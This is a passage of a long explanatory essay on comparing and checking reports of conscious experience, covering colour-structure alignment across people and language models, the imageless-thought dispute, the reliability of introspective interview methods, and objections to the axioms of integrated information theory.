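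The failure to align typical groups with atypical ones is more surprising. In one example, their distances had a correlation of 0.66, which many researchers would take as a sign that the structures are similar. But in the team's simulations with correlations of about 0.7, alignment could be nearly perfect or no better than chance. Alignment probably failed here because reds and greens lay close together on the atypical map and far apart on the typical one. The best match also fit consistently worse between the two kinds of group than within either, so symmetry alone doesn't explain the failure.

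This comparison is weaker because the two groups did different versions of the task. People with typical vision rated differences from 0 to 7, while the colour-blind participants used a scale from −4 to 4 without a zero, and the discs appeared in different places. The change in procedure probably didn't move red towards green, but it could have added to the mismatch. Giving some people with typical vision the other version of the task would have shown whether it did.

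### What pooling hides

The team tried groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. The result was clearly better than chance for every random sample only with groups of 128. The smaller groups also consisted of people with typical vision, so when their structures failed to align, this can't show that their experiences differed. A failure to align is evidence of a difference only if there are enough ratings for similar structures to align.

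Pooling ratings also assumes that each colour has the same place in different people's structures, which alignment was supposed to avoid assuming. For example, if one person rates red against green and another rates red against blue, putting both ratings in the same table assumes that the red disc has the same place in both people's structures. Alignment doesn't require this assumption between the two groups, but each group's map still depends on it for the people within that group.

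A match between the average maps of two random groups from the same population also can't show that any two people have similar colour spaces. If a tenth of all people had a very unusual colour space, each group of 128 would contain about thirteen of them, and the two averages would still match. The match does show that the average map is stable and irregular enough to align. It also gives some reason to think that people don't differ wildly, because a mixture of very different structures would probably blur the map. The team describes these comparisons partly as a check that the method works, and says in a University of Tokyo press release that it "could not say anything about individual differences".

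In a 2026 preprint, *Robust individual alignment of color qualia structures*, Togashi, Oizumi and colleagues turned to comparing individuals. They estimate that aligning two people would require more than 4,000 ratings from each, which would take almost eight hours at the pace of the online experiment. They hope to use the structure of colour experience to classify people whose experience is unusual. The most useful comparison in such a study would be between two maps of the same person's colour experience, made on different days. If Ann's map from Monday matches her map from Friday no better than it matches Ben's, the study has found no difference between Ann and Ben.

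Colour is a favourable case for comparing people because their visual systems are built in much the same way. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* proposes comparing people in two stages, with the second only for structures that people learn. Its theory predicts that learned structures will differ from person to person, so the aim of the second stage is to measure how far two people agree. Alignment can show whether they agree on individual items or only on broad categories.

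Some comparisons don't need alignment. Kusano, Saigo and Tsuchiya (2026), whose work Hendren and colleagues describe, use a number called magnitude to measure how many effectively distinct points a single structure has. For two points at distance *d*, the standard definition gives

magnitude = 2 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

If red and green are 3 apart for one person, the magnitude is about 1.9, so they count as nearly two colours. If they are only 0.2 apart for another, it is about 1.1. Comparing magnitudes could show that one person's colours are less varied than another's, but it can't replace alignment, because two people with the same magnitude may still have very different structures.

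### Children and adults

Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues asked children and adults to rate the similarity of nine colours on a four-point scale. The children were 3 to 12 years old in Japan and 6 to 8 in China, and the adults were Japanese. The youngest used a touch screen, but only about half of the three-year-olds finished and gave reliable answers. The team found similar structures across ages and in both countries, although the ratings of some pairs changed with age. They took the similarity as support for the view that the structure of colour experience emerges early.

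In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, a reply to the study, Bosten and Franklin (2025) argue that the changes with age could be noise. They simulated children by making the answers of randomly chosen adults in the data less reliable. For a simulated three-year-old, they replaced 20% of the ratings of different colours with random ones, and for a twelve-year-old, 5%. They also added variation to each rating, more for younger children. The simulated children showed the same changes with age as the real ones.

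Noise can change an average rating because the scale has ends. Suppose the right rating for a pair of colours is 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, and a distracted child is equally likely to be off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The answers would be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the child has to choose 1 instead of 0. The average is then 2.2, even though the child sees the colours as an adult does.

The simulation removes the evidence that colour experience changes as children grow up, though it doesn't prove that it stays the same. It fits the main finding well, since the simulated children were adults with noise added. The main finding is limited, however, because at least one of the comparisons correlated each child's ratings with the adult average, colour by colour, and so assumed that a child's red corresponds to an adult's red.

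Bosten and Franklin also doubt that the study was about experience at all. Fairly simple models of signals from the eye can account for maps of colour similarity, and development at any stage between the retina and the cortex could change the ratings. This is a good reason not to attribute a change in ratings specifically to experience, but a weaker reason to think we can learn nothing about experience from the ratings, because what we experience also depends on signals from the eye.

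### The inverted spectrum

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke described a possibility that seems to make it impossible to compare different people's experiences. Tomatoes might look to one person the way grass looks to another, and grass might look to the first person the way tomatoes look to the second. Both learned the word "red" from tomatoes, so both call tomatoes red, and no conversation would reveal the difference.

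Alignment could reveal some inversions of this kind. Suppose Ben has the same range of experiences as Ann but gets them from different objects. If the range is irregular enough, the best match will pair Ann's tomato with Ben's grass, as in the earlier example of the tomato and the lemon. The test would have to compare individuals, because pooling their data would hide a few inverted people.

The test would not detect an inversion that preserves every distance, such as exchanging red with green in the perfect square. Kawakita and colleagues suggest that comparisons across the senses would help. For instance, if red seemed similar to the sound of a trumpet but green did not, exchanging the two colors would no longer preserve every relation.

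Comparing more relations doesn't help if all the qualities differ at once. The philosopher Keith Allen objects in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that if red looks different to two people, every other colour may look different to them too, while the relations between the colours stay the same. Two people's colour spaces could then match perfectly without sharing a single quality, just as a pianist can play a tune in a higher key, changing every note but keeping all the intervals.

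If relations fix a quality, as the argument from the Yoneda lemma suggests, then two such people would have the same qualities after all. That philosophical claim would need its own defence. A successful alignment can't supply one, because people who reject the claim also expect the match.

In *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, a reply to criticism of an earlier version of their paper, Kawakita and colleagues say they assume that people with the same qualia will have the same similarity relations, but not the reverse. On that assumption, matching similarity relations are necessary for two people to have the same colour experiences but don't prove that they do. The researchers also say they have moderated the paper's "philosophical overreach".

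Two people with identical experiences must feel the same similarities between colours, but researchers have only their ratings, which can still differ. The two might use the scale differently, or one might pay more attention to lightness and the other to hue. Before concluding that their experiences differ, a researcher has to rule out these explanations, for example by testing whether their maps still fail to match when both make a different kind of judgment about the same colours.

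### Colour similarities from language models

Large language models learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate similarity in six areas, including colour, pitch and taste. The ratings correlated with people's in all six, and maps made from the models' ratings recovered the colour circle and the spiral that represents musical pitch.

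A correlation compares the ratings pair by pair. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) instead aligned the models' structures with people's without using labels to match the colours. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with a standard colour space, in which distances come from a formula, for comparison. In their 2025 paper, they call the language models' structure "strikingly similar" to that of people with typical colour vision. The colour-blind participants, who do experience colours, matched that group barely better than chance.

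The researchers and Allen both take the result as a warning that matching structures are not enough to show that something has colour experiences. The models can get the right answers in other ways. As Allen notes, they receive the colours as codes for how much red, green and blue light a screen should produce, and a formula can turn such codes into distances, so this step needs no colour vision. The models have also learned from text by people who do see colours. People, too, can rate colours without looking at them, as in the study with made-up colour names.

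A more recent study, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), supports this explanation. GPT-4 rated how strongly colours go with various concepts, and its ratings correlated strongly with people's. The study attributes this to patterns in the language and colour information on the web. A model can thus reproduce human judgments about colour because its training material reflects them.

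Aligning different people's structures still has some value despite these results. We have reasons to think that other people experience colours, such as their having eyes and brains like ours, and we lack those reasons for a language model. Given those reasons, a match between two people is evidence against any difference in their experiences that would have changed the distances. But the match can't be our reason for thinking that they have experiences at all.

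Language doesn't always capture so much of the structure. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* (2024) compared people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions of the same materials. The two structures matched for broad categories but not item by item. In such an area, it would be harder for a language model to reproduce people's judgments from text alone. If a model did so anyway, the traces of human descriptions in its training text would explain the match less completely than they do for colour, but the match still wouldn't show that the model experienced anything.

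## Checking whether first-person findings can be reproduced

When people rate how similar two colours look, a researcher can calculate how well one person's ratings agree with another's, or with the same person's from an hour earlier. But many findings about experience are descriptions rather than numbers. Suppose three people decide whether a whale is heavier than a bus, then say what went through their minds. One reports picturing a whale, another reports hearing the question in their head, and the third reports just knowing the answer. They may have had different experiences, or had the same experience and described it differently.

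A claim about what all experiences of some kind are like becomes doubtful if careful people vary the same experience and keep reaching opposite results. Agreement would not prove the claim right, though, because people can share a mistake.

### The dispute over imageless thought

The best-known conflict of this sort was between Oswald Külpe's laboratory in Würzburg and Edward Titchener's at Cornell University. Both men had trained with Wundt in Leipzig. Titchener held that everything in consciousness consists of sensations, images and simple feelings, but Külpe's group came to think that some thoughts contain none of these.

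The Würzburg researchers set short tasks and asked people to describe their experience immediately afterwards. In 1901 Karl Marbe had people lift two weights and say which was heavier. They described sensations and images, but nothing that made their answer a judgment. In the same year, August Mayer and Johannes Orth asked people to respond to a word with the first word that came to mind, and some reported states they could describe neither as images nor as acts of will. In 1907 Karl Bühler asked people difficult yes-or-no questions and had them interpret aphorisms. The participants often said they had grasped the point without any word or picture.

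Trained observers at Cornell who described similar episodes reported faint images and bodily sensations, such as slight muscle tension. Titchener had images even for abstract ideas, and pictured "meaning" as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark. He suspected that the Würzburg observers had reported what they were thinking about instead of what thinking was like.

*Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* notes that Wundt, like Titchener, rejected imageless thought, but on rather different grounds. Wundt objected that Bühler's procedure was not a real experiment, because a person struggling with an unexpected question can't also observe the struggle, and nobody can have the same thought again under the same conditions.

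In *Imageless Thought* (1911), the psychologist James Rowland Angell asked separately whether an exhaustive description of someone's thinking could contain no images, and whether a person could begin a voluntary action from a "pure thought" alone. The word "exhaustive" helps to explain why nobody settled the dispute, since a report of no image counts only if the person would have noticed a faint one. Titchener's side could always say that the observer had missed an image, and Külpe's side could always say that an image had accompanied the thought without being part of it, or that looking for an image had produced one. Anyone who now looks for a picture of the whale will probably find one, but can't tell whether it was there before.

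The participants weren't neutral either, because each laboratory relied largely on people who knew what its head believed. Külpe was one of Bühler's main observers. In a textbook that Titchener translated into English in 1895, Külpe had already written that people seldom call up an image of an earlier encounter when they recognise something. In a footnote, he gave his own experience as the evidence and added that other people's must be the same. The observers at Cornell had learned to introspect from Titchener.

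In the usual story, the two laboratories contradicted each other, nobody could say which was right, and psychologists gave up introspection. *Imageless Thought* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, reports that the psychologist Russell Hurlburt reexamined the debate and concluded that the subjects had agreed. *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy* makes this argument at chapter length. If this argument is right, subjects in both laboratories described similar episodes, and the psychologists disagreed about how to classify them.

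Hurlburt had a reason to want this result, because he had found something like imageless thought with a new method and did not want readers to dismiss it as introspection. But the reinterpretation is plausible, since a report like "I knew the answer, and my neck was a little tense" could support either side. In 1980 the historian Kurt Danziger doubted another part of the story, arguing that introspection declined largely because psychologists had become interested in practical questions they could not answer with it.

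### Counting sensations

Introspectors supposedly also contradicted each other about the number of elementary sensations. In 1896 Titchener put the total at more than 42,415, with 30,850 for the eye, 11,550 for the ear and a handful for the rest of the body. Külpe put the number of distinguishable colours at about 150.

Külpe and Titchener were counting different things. Külpe agreed that nobody sees a colour without some brightness, but he treated brightness as a separate series and based his figure of 150 on experiments that disregarded changes in brightness as far as possible. Titchener counted each combination of colour and brightness separately, because he considered a grey that becomes lighter to be a different sensation. If each of Külpe's 150 colours came in 200 levels of brightness, for example, there would be 30,000 combinations, which is close to Titchener's figure for the eye.

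Neither figure came from someone introspecting and counting. Titchener compiled the list from many observers' attempts to tell stimuli apart, and remarked that nobody had experienced every item on it. Külpe declined to say whether people feel as many qualities as they can distinguish. The two counts therefore show that a count depends on first deciding what to treat as one aspect, as it does in Kleiner and Ludwig's test, and not that introspection gave conflicting answers.

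### Schwitzgebel's doubts and some narrower ones

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is the best-known recent critic of introspection. Belt (2020), in *Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered*, distinguishes three of Schwitzgebel's arguments: that people's reports vary more than their experiences plausibly do, that most people are badly wrong about some basic features of their experience, and that people can't answer some questions about their experience.

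The argument from variation works best when reports change but experiences probably haven't. Around 1950, most Americans asked about their dreams said they dreamt mainly in black and white, while most people now say they dream in colour. Schwitzgebel thinks the more likely explanation is that people compared their dreams to films and reported accordingly, though the dreams themselves may have changed along with films and television. Similarly, some people insist that a coin seen at an angle looks elliptical and others that it looks round, and it is hard to believe that their visual experiences differ that much.

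The argument from error can be illustrated with a playing card. If you look straight ahead, hold the card out to one side at arm's length, and move it slowly towards the centre of your view without looking at it, you will notice it moving long before you can tell its colour. It has to come surprisingly close to the centre before you can name the card. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also uses this test. According to Belt, many people admit afterwards that they were wrong to think their visual field was sharp all the way to the edges.

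The test clearly shows how little people can identify in their peripheral vision, but it is less clear that they were wrong about their experience. Someone who says "I see detail everywhere" may mean that they find detail wherever they look, which is true. The test refutes them only if they meant that all the detail is present at once.

The argument from uncertainty is harder to answer. When you picture the front of your home, does the whole front appear in detail, or only the part you are thinking about? Did the door have a colour before you read this question? Were you feeling your shoes a minute ago? You can feel them now, but that may be because I mentioned them.

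Other philosophers have narrower doubts. In 2010 Tim Bayne and Maja Spener recommended humility about introspection, by which they meant trusting it on some questions and not on others. *The phenomenology of attentional control* (Sparby, Cysarz and colleagues, 2024) explains Bayne's distinction between "scaffolded" and "freestanding" judgments. My judgment that I am experiencing a red tomato is scaffolded by the tomato in front of me, but nothing comparable supports a judgment about how I reached a decision.

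This suggests that researchers should ask about perceived things where they can, as in the example of the three coloured chips. But a scaffold can make agreement less informative. If ten people say that the tomato looks red to them, they may be reporting only that the tomato is red. Spener has since proposed checking introspection through practical abilities that depend on it. For instance, when a patient tells an optician which lens looks sharper, the report can be checked by whether the resulting glasses work.

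### Dennett and the lone phenomenologist

Dennett objects to phenomenologists' procedure as well as their accuracy. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that they describe their own experience and assume that everyone else will find the same. He called this the "first-person-plural presumption", because they move from "I" to "we" without asking anyone else. Külpe's footnote about recognition is a good example of this. Belt compares Dennett's "lone-wolf" phenomenologist to an experimenter who runs a pilot study on themselves and never tests other people.

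Dennett wanted researchers to collect first-person reports from many people and treat them as data about how things seem to those people, leaving open whether the people are right. But he said that a science built directly on first-person observation had "no methods, no data, no results, no future, no promise".

Belt replies that Husserl never meant his method for one person working alone. Phenomenologists vary an example partly to remove what is personal, and then submit the result to others. Zahavi likewise stresses that a community can correct the descriptions. Gutland adds that introspection reveals both personal quirks and general features, and that the difficulty is telling them apart.

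This answers the charge that phenomenology is private in principle, but it doesn't show that phenomenologists actually correct each other. A description that could be corrected can go uncorrected for decades if nobody checks it with other people. Varying an example by yourself also doesn't remove every personal quirk, since someone with vivid mental images may never imagine a thought without them.

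Belt concludes that scepticism about reflection is plausible only as a matter of degree, and that reflection is more reliable in some conditions than in others. That seems right, but it means somebody has to find out how reliable reflection is in each condition.

In a group study by Sparby and others, six colleagues with experience of meditation or similar practices spent about a month directing their attention to an apple seed and then to an imagined one. They also tried to attend to whatever was directing their attention. All six reported that their minds wandered, and five mentioned joy. But they disagreed on the main question. One found it "very easy to rest in the source" of attention, while another found it impossible.

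Some of this disagreement is probably about words. The participant who called it impossible also wrote that one can become aware of the source through its effects on the object, and the paper quotes this person on both sides. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the six discussed their experiences during the study. After two weeks they found that they had been doing different things and had to clarify the tasks. One of the six then sorted all the reports into themes, so we can't tell from the study whether another analyst would have found the same ones.

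### Agreement between two interviewers

Hurlburt designed descriptive experience sampling to avoid general questions about what someone's experience is like. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments during their ordinary day. They note what was in their awareness just before the beep, and an interviewer questions them about it within about a day.

Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, argues that the best-known evidence against introspection doesn't apply to the beeper method. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. But Hurlburt points out that they allowed that people might do better if someone interrupted them during the process, told them to pay attention and coached them. The beeper method does all three,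 and it avoids asking why something happened. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics who cite Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal.

This shows only that the method might work. To test it, Hurlburt and Heavey (2002), in *Interobserver Reliability of Descriptive Experience Sampling*, recruited ten students with widely differing levels of psychological distress. Heavey was sceptical of the method at the outset. Each researcher interviewed every student separately about the same moments. They discarded the first day's interviews as practice, which left six moments per student, or 60 in all. For each moment, both researchers recorded which of 16 features were present. Only five were common enough to analyse.

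Simple percentages exaggerate agreement about features that are usually absent, so Hurlburt and Heavey also calculated kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, "sensory awareness", which means paying particular attention to a sensation such as the coldness of a drink, occurred in 22% of the moments. Two interviewers who assigned it at random at that rate would agree 0.22² + 0.78² = 66% of the time. The real interviewers agreed 83% of the time. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is (0.83 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.5.

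| Feature | Agreement on single moments | Kappa | Correlation of each student's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 97% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Inner speech | 95% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Feelings | 92% | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Unsymbolized thinking | 90% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Sensory awareness | 83% | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Agreement was lowest for sensory awareness because the interviewers found it hard to separate from feelings. They counted chest pain as a feeling if it was part of being anxious, but as sensory awareness if the student was attending to the pain itself. The last column shows that two interviewers can agree about how often a student has some kind of experience while disagreeing about particular moments. Kappa is a better guide for anyone who wants to know what one experience was like.

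The fourth row, on unsymbolized thinking, bears on the old dispute. Unsymbolized thinking is having a definite thought without words, images or other symbols (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008, *Unsymbolized thinking*). The method's inventor and a sceptic mostly agreed on when students reported it, but both interviewers used Hurlburt's list of features, which included it. An interviewer trained by Titchener might have kept asking until the student mentioned a bodily sensation, such as a tense neck.

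Another weakness of the design is that each student talked to both interviewers, one after the other, at the same meeting, so they could repeat what they had said the first time. Hurlburt and Heavey reply that the students didn't know anybody was rating their answers, but a student who wrongly told the first interviewer about an image would probably tell the second one too. The figures therefore show that two interviewers can draw out and classify a description in much the same way, but not that the description fits the moment before the beep. Hurlburt and Heavey say that consistent liars could have produced the same figures. At that time, only Hurlburt and colleagues had used the method, and they called for tests by other laboratories.

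### Noticing a swapped photograph

Experimenters can also test an interview by asking about something they can check. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People detected only 13% of the swaps immediately, and in most cases they explained a choice they had not made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reproduced the low detection rate with a computerised version in Singapore, finding a similar 16.9%.

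In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 students and added an interview after one of each student's three swapped choices. Their method, now usually called the micro-phenomenological interview, helps someone relive a single episode and describe how it unfolded. The interviewer kept the photograph face down, took the student back to the moment when the two faces appeared, and asked questions that mentioned no content, such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" If the student began to give reasons, the interviewer steered the conversation back to what the student had done. One student described zooming in on a mouth, and another remembered laying one face over the other like a tracing.

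The students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after the interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it. (Elsewhere the paper gives totals of 24 and 46, which makes little difference.) These figures include swaps that students identified only later, in some cases after the experimenter had revealed the trick. They noticed 8 of the 25 swaps and 5 of the 48 as soon as they saw the photograph again.

This is good evidence that people can remember more about a choice than they do when someone just asks for their reasons, but weaker evidence for this particular way of interviewing. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, during which students repeatedly recalled the original faces with no photograph to mislead them. After their other two swapped choices, the same students saw the wrong face straight away and had to explain choosing it. Half an hour of ordinary questions with the photograph face down might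 have worked as well, but the experiment had no such comparison group.

The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this by arguing that the interviewer never suggested what the faces looked like, and that the recordings would show any such suggestion. But an interviewer who knows about a swap could still try harder in that interview.

The experiment also can't show whether the descriptions of choosing were right. Someone may correctly remember the chosen face and still be wrong about having zoomed in on the mouth. The experiment doesn't measure agreement between interviewers either, because only one person interviewed each student about a given choice.

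### Analysts who read the same transcripts

The American psychologist Amedeo Giorgi adapted Husserl's imagined variation to the analysis of interview transcripts. The analyst reads the whole transcript, divides it wherever the meaning shifts, and restates each part in psychological terms. The analyst then imagines variations of the experience to find the features it must have, and writes a short statement of its structure using only those features.

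Alhazmi and Kaufmann (2022), in *Phenomenological Qualitative Methods Applied to the Analysis of Cross-Cultural Experience*, give guidance for this kind of research, drawing on studies of Saudi students who moved from a gender-segregated society to a mixed one. They tell the researcher to look for the essential and invariant structure of the experience. If several students mentioned embarrassment at sitting beside someone of the opposite sex, an analyst using imagined variation would ask whether a student without that embarrassment could still have experienced this transition, and two analysts might answer differently.

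We can't use the figures for Hurlburt and Heavey's interviews to estimate how often analysts would disagree like this, because those interviewers ticked features on a ready-made list, whereas here each analyst writes their own statement. Researchers could test this by giving the same transcripts to two analysts who had not discussed them, then asking a third person, who didn't know which analyst had written what, to judge which statements matched. Readers should look for a result of this kind before accepting a structure as essential.

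Some researchers wouldn't regard disagreement as a failure. Alhazmi and Kaufmann describe research as a journey rather than a recipe, and its results as the product of a dialogue between researcher and participant. This view is reasonable if the aim is to illuminate some people's lives. But if two analysts find incompatible "essential" structures in the same transcripts, at least one of them is wrong about what is essential.

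Micro-phenomenologists also rely on an analyst's judgment when they compare people. The 2026 study *Micro-phenomenology of immersion and perceived presences under DMT* arranged each person's experience into phases, then used "an informal visual search" to find patterns that recurred across people. Such a search may well find something important, but the only way to check it is for another analyst to search the same tables without having seen the first result.

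### Where disagreements come from

If two people disagree because their experiences really differ, each should give the same kind of answer on another day and to another interviewer. The difference may also affect what they can do. The difference between people with and without mental images has some support of this kind, since Keogh and Pearson found it in a visual test as well as in questionnaires. Titchener and Külpe may have disagreed partly because one had unusually vivid images and the other didn't.

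Attention can change the experience someone is trying to describe. Someone who spends the day watching for sensations in their feet will have more of them. If this explains a disagreement, people told in advance what to look for should report it more often than people interrupted by an unexpected beep and asked about the moment just before. Describing an experience can also affect it. *The lived experience of remembering a ‘good’ interview* treats putting an experience into words as an intervention, and says that a micro-phenomenological interview produces a re-enactment of the original experience rather than a full recovery of it.

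Memory errors should become more common as the delay grows, although the swapped photographs show that they can occur after only a few seconds. A researcher can detect them by asking some people immediately and others later, or by including a detail that can be checked. Confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, because people whose photographs had been swapped sounded about as certain as they did when explaining their real choices.

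Disagreements about wording tend to shrink when people describe an example without the disputed term. Two people who disagree about whether they had a "feeling" may agree that their chest hurt and that they were attending to the pain. If they still disagree after describing several examples this way, they probably disagree about more than the word.

Training towards a theory produces agreement within a laboratory and disagreement between laboratories. In one exercise in Titchener's textbook, for example, the reader presses a blunt rod against their chest until it hurts, while an assistant blows a painfully shrill whistle. Titchener tells readers that after a few trials they will introspect well enough to convince themselves that the two pains have the same quality. Anyone who still noticed a difference would have concluded that they needed more practice. The best test of whether training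 is responsible would be to assign new observers to the two laboratories at random and see whether their reports come to match those of their teachers.

### Safeguards, and whether they help

Hurlburt, in *100 things to know about pristine inner experience*, recommends setting presuppositions aside and working in repeated rounds, so that people get better at describing their experience. Probably nobody can set all their presuppositions aside. *Presuppositions and Background Assumptions* (Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel, 2011) discusses the philosopher Christopher Hill's view that trying to do so is futile, because any description uses concepts from some theory. Hill would instead give participants a better, scientific set of concepts. That may reduce disagreements about words, but if the concepts are wrong, all the participants will learn the same mistake. A researcher who teaches participants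 these concepts should also have a second group who first describe the experience in their own words.

Asking about single moments is probably worthwhile. Hurlburt's participants sometimes took half an hour to describe one second, so a question about a whole afternoon would miss a great deal. But Hurlburt and Heavey (2004) warn that there is nothing magic about a beeper. Their reliability study found good agreement using the whole procedure, but it had no comparison group without a beeper, so it can't show how much the beeper contributed.

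Some precautions take almost no effort. In a group study, each person can write down their description before hearing anyone else's, which Sparby's group did not do. Researchers can also approach a limit from both sides, because people who expect a change tend to report it too early. When Titchener measured the faintest audible tick, the experimenter moved a watch away until the listener stopped hearing it, then started beyond that point and brought it back. Someone who shortens a note until it becomes a click should likewise start again from the click and lengthen it.

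The interviewer should not know what the study predicts or which trials are unusual. Olivares, Vargas and colleagues (2015), in *Neurophenomenology revisited*, consider a double-blind interview as one way to address the problem of comparing results across interviewers and participants. In the photograph experiment, one person could have swapped the cards while another asked the questions. Petitmengin and colleagues considered this but decided against it, partly to keep the original conditions.

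Little evidence shows that any of these precautions makes reports more reliable, and Sparby and colleagues, who favour introspective research, also call the evidence scarce. The rise in detected swaps from 33% to 80% is among the clearest results, but it doesn't show which part of the interview helped.

Researchers can also check whether differences in people's reports correlate with something they can measure separately. Olivares and colleagues describe an experiment by Antoine Lutz and colleagues in which people pressed a button when a three-dimensional figure emerged from a pattern of dots. The participants had practised describing their state of mind, and after each trial they said how ready they had been. When they had felt well prepared, a widespread pattern of synchronised brain activity appeared at the front of the head before the figure emerged. This pattern was missing when they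 had felt unprepared. A later pattern, linked to pressing the button, came after about 300 milliseconds when they were prepared and 600 when they were not.

The reports therefore picked out a real difference between trials that averaging all the trials would have hidden. This doesn't establish that "ready" is the best description of what the participants felt. To find out whether the practice helped, researchers would have to run the same experiment with people who had not practised and see whether their reports sorted the trials equally well.

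## Using the results as evidence for a theory of consciousness

A theory of consciousness should explain which physical systems have experiences and why those experiences feel the way they do. Most researchers start with the brain, but defenders of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, start with introspection. They look for properties that every experience must have, which they call axioms, and then ask what a physical system must be like to have such experiences. Their theory therefore depends heavily on what imagined variation can establish.

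*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) begins with the existence of experience, which nobody can doubt without experiencing the doubt. It then lists five axioms. Every experience exists for whoever has it (intrinsicality), is this specific experience (information), is a single whole (integration), includes certain contents and no others (exclusion), and has parts that stand in relations to one another (composition). For example, someone who wakes up and sees a white wall and a bed experiences the whole scene but not the wall behind their head.

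### Trying to conceive of an experience without the property

Hendren and colleagues explain that one tests a possible axiom by trying to conceive of an experience that lacks the property it describes. If this leads to a contradiction, the property is essential. Space fails the test because someone can at least suppose, without contradiction, an experience of only the smell of lavender, which takes up no room. The test is stricter than Husserl's variation in one respect, because it requires the case to be absurd, not just impossible to picture.

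Written out line by line, the argument for integration is as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has an experience that is not a whole.
2. The experience then divides into separate parts, such as the left and right halves of a view, which the person does not experience together.
3. Each part is therefore an experience of its own.
4. Each of these two experiences is a whole.
5. We have therefore conceived of two whole experiences, and not of one experience that isn't a whole.
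6. Since the attempt always ends this way, every experience must be a whole.

The argument for integration may show only that we count experiences by their unity, which Schlick would have called a rule about words. One could prove in the same way that every island is a single piece of land. If we try to conceive of an island in two pieces, with sea between them, we end up conceiving of two islands. We learn from this how we count islands, but nothing about where the land is.

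A more substantial claim would be that a person has only one experience at a time. The argument can't establish this, because it ends with a person who has two experiences at once. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In some tests, these patients cannot name an object shown on their left but can pick it out with their left hand. Some researchers have concluded that such a patient has two streams of experience, and each stream could still be a whole.

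The argument also assumes that an experience that isn't unified must divide into separate experiences. Suppose someone experiences a light together with a sound, and the sound together with an itch, but not the light together with the itch. This experience isn't unified, but it doesn't divide into two separate ones, because the sound belongs to both pairs. The philosopher Michael Lockwood took this possibility seriously. It is hard to imagine, but the description contains no obvious contradiction. A defender could rule it out by appealing to the axiom that every experience has definite limits. But the argument for integration would then depend on another axiom, and Tononi (2015), in *Integrated information theory*, wanted the axioms to be independent.

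### Bayne's objections and the replies

In *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, Bayne (2018) argues that none of the theory's axioms is both self-evident and able to rule out a serious theory of consciousness.

Integration could mean that any two things a person experiences at once combine into something more, as "SO" and "NO" combine into the word "SONO". But someone can hear birdsong and feel an ache without the two combining into anything. It could also mean that each part of an experience requires all the others, but then two people in different moods could never have the same experience of a shape. Or it could mean that no experience is built out of simpler ones. Bayne has some sympathy with this view, but thinks introspection can't establish it, because an experience built from simpler ones might feel the same.

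Defenders reply that even unrelated contents occur together. For example, an unrelated flash and bang still make up one experience of a flash and a bang. This reply avoids the birdsong example by weakening the claim. The weaker claim is very plausible for human beings, but few theorists would deny it.

Bayne finds the same difficulty with the other four axioms, as they stood in 2018.

| Axiom | A version that is hard to deny | A stronger version, and Bayne's objection |
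|---|---|---|
| Existence | Experience exists | It depends on nothing outside the subject; several philosophers deny this |
| Composition | Ordinary human experience has parts | All experience has parts; a newborn's or a very simple creature's may not |
| Information | Each experience is the way it is, but so is each toaster | Seeing light requires being able to see many other things; people who have lost colour vision still see light |
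| Exclusion | Some contents are present and others absent | No content is vague; one can see a striped tiger without seeing a definite number of stripes |

In the online exchange *Symposium on Bayne, “On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory”*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch replies that an axiom can be self-evident on introspection even if people reject it for other reasons, such as a general view about the mind. People can also misjudge their own experience. An axiom would gain support if experiments on people who can report their experiences confirmed the matching physical claim. Mørch thinks we need a principle of this kind anyway, because we can't learn about unresponsive patients, distant animal species or machines from experiments alone.

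Bayne answers that introspection might reveal what all human experience must be like, but not what an octopus's experience must be like, since human experience may be highly unusual. This seems to me the stronger position. Defenders could reply that a contradiction rules out a kind of experience for octopuses as well as for humans. But their clearest contradiction, the one about integration, may depend only on how we count experiences.

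The philosopher Colin Klein suggests treating the axioms as mathematicians now treat Euclid's. The theory's axioms would define a class of possible systems, and whether anything in the world belongs to that class would be a separate question. Introspection would then provide a hypothesis rather than a proven starting point, which is much less than the theory's defenders want but is what their method can support.

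### How the axioms have changed

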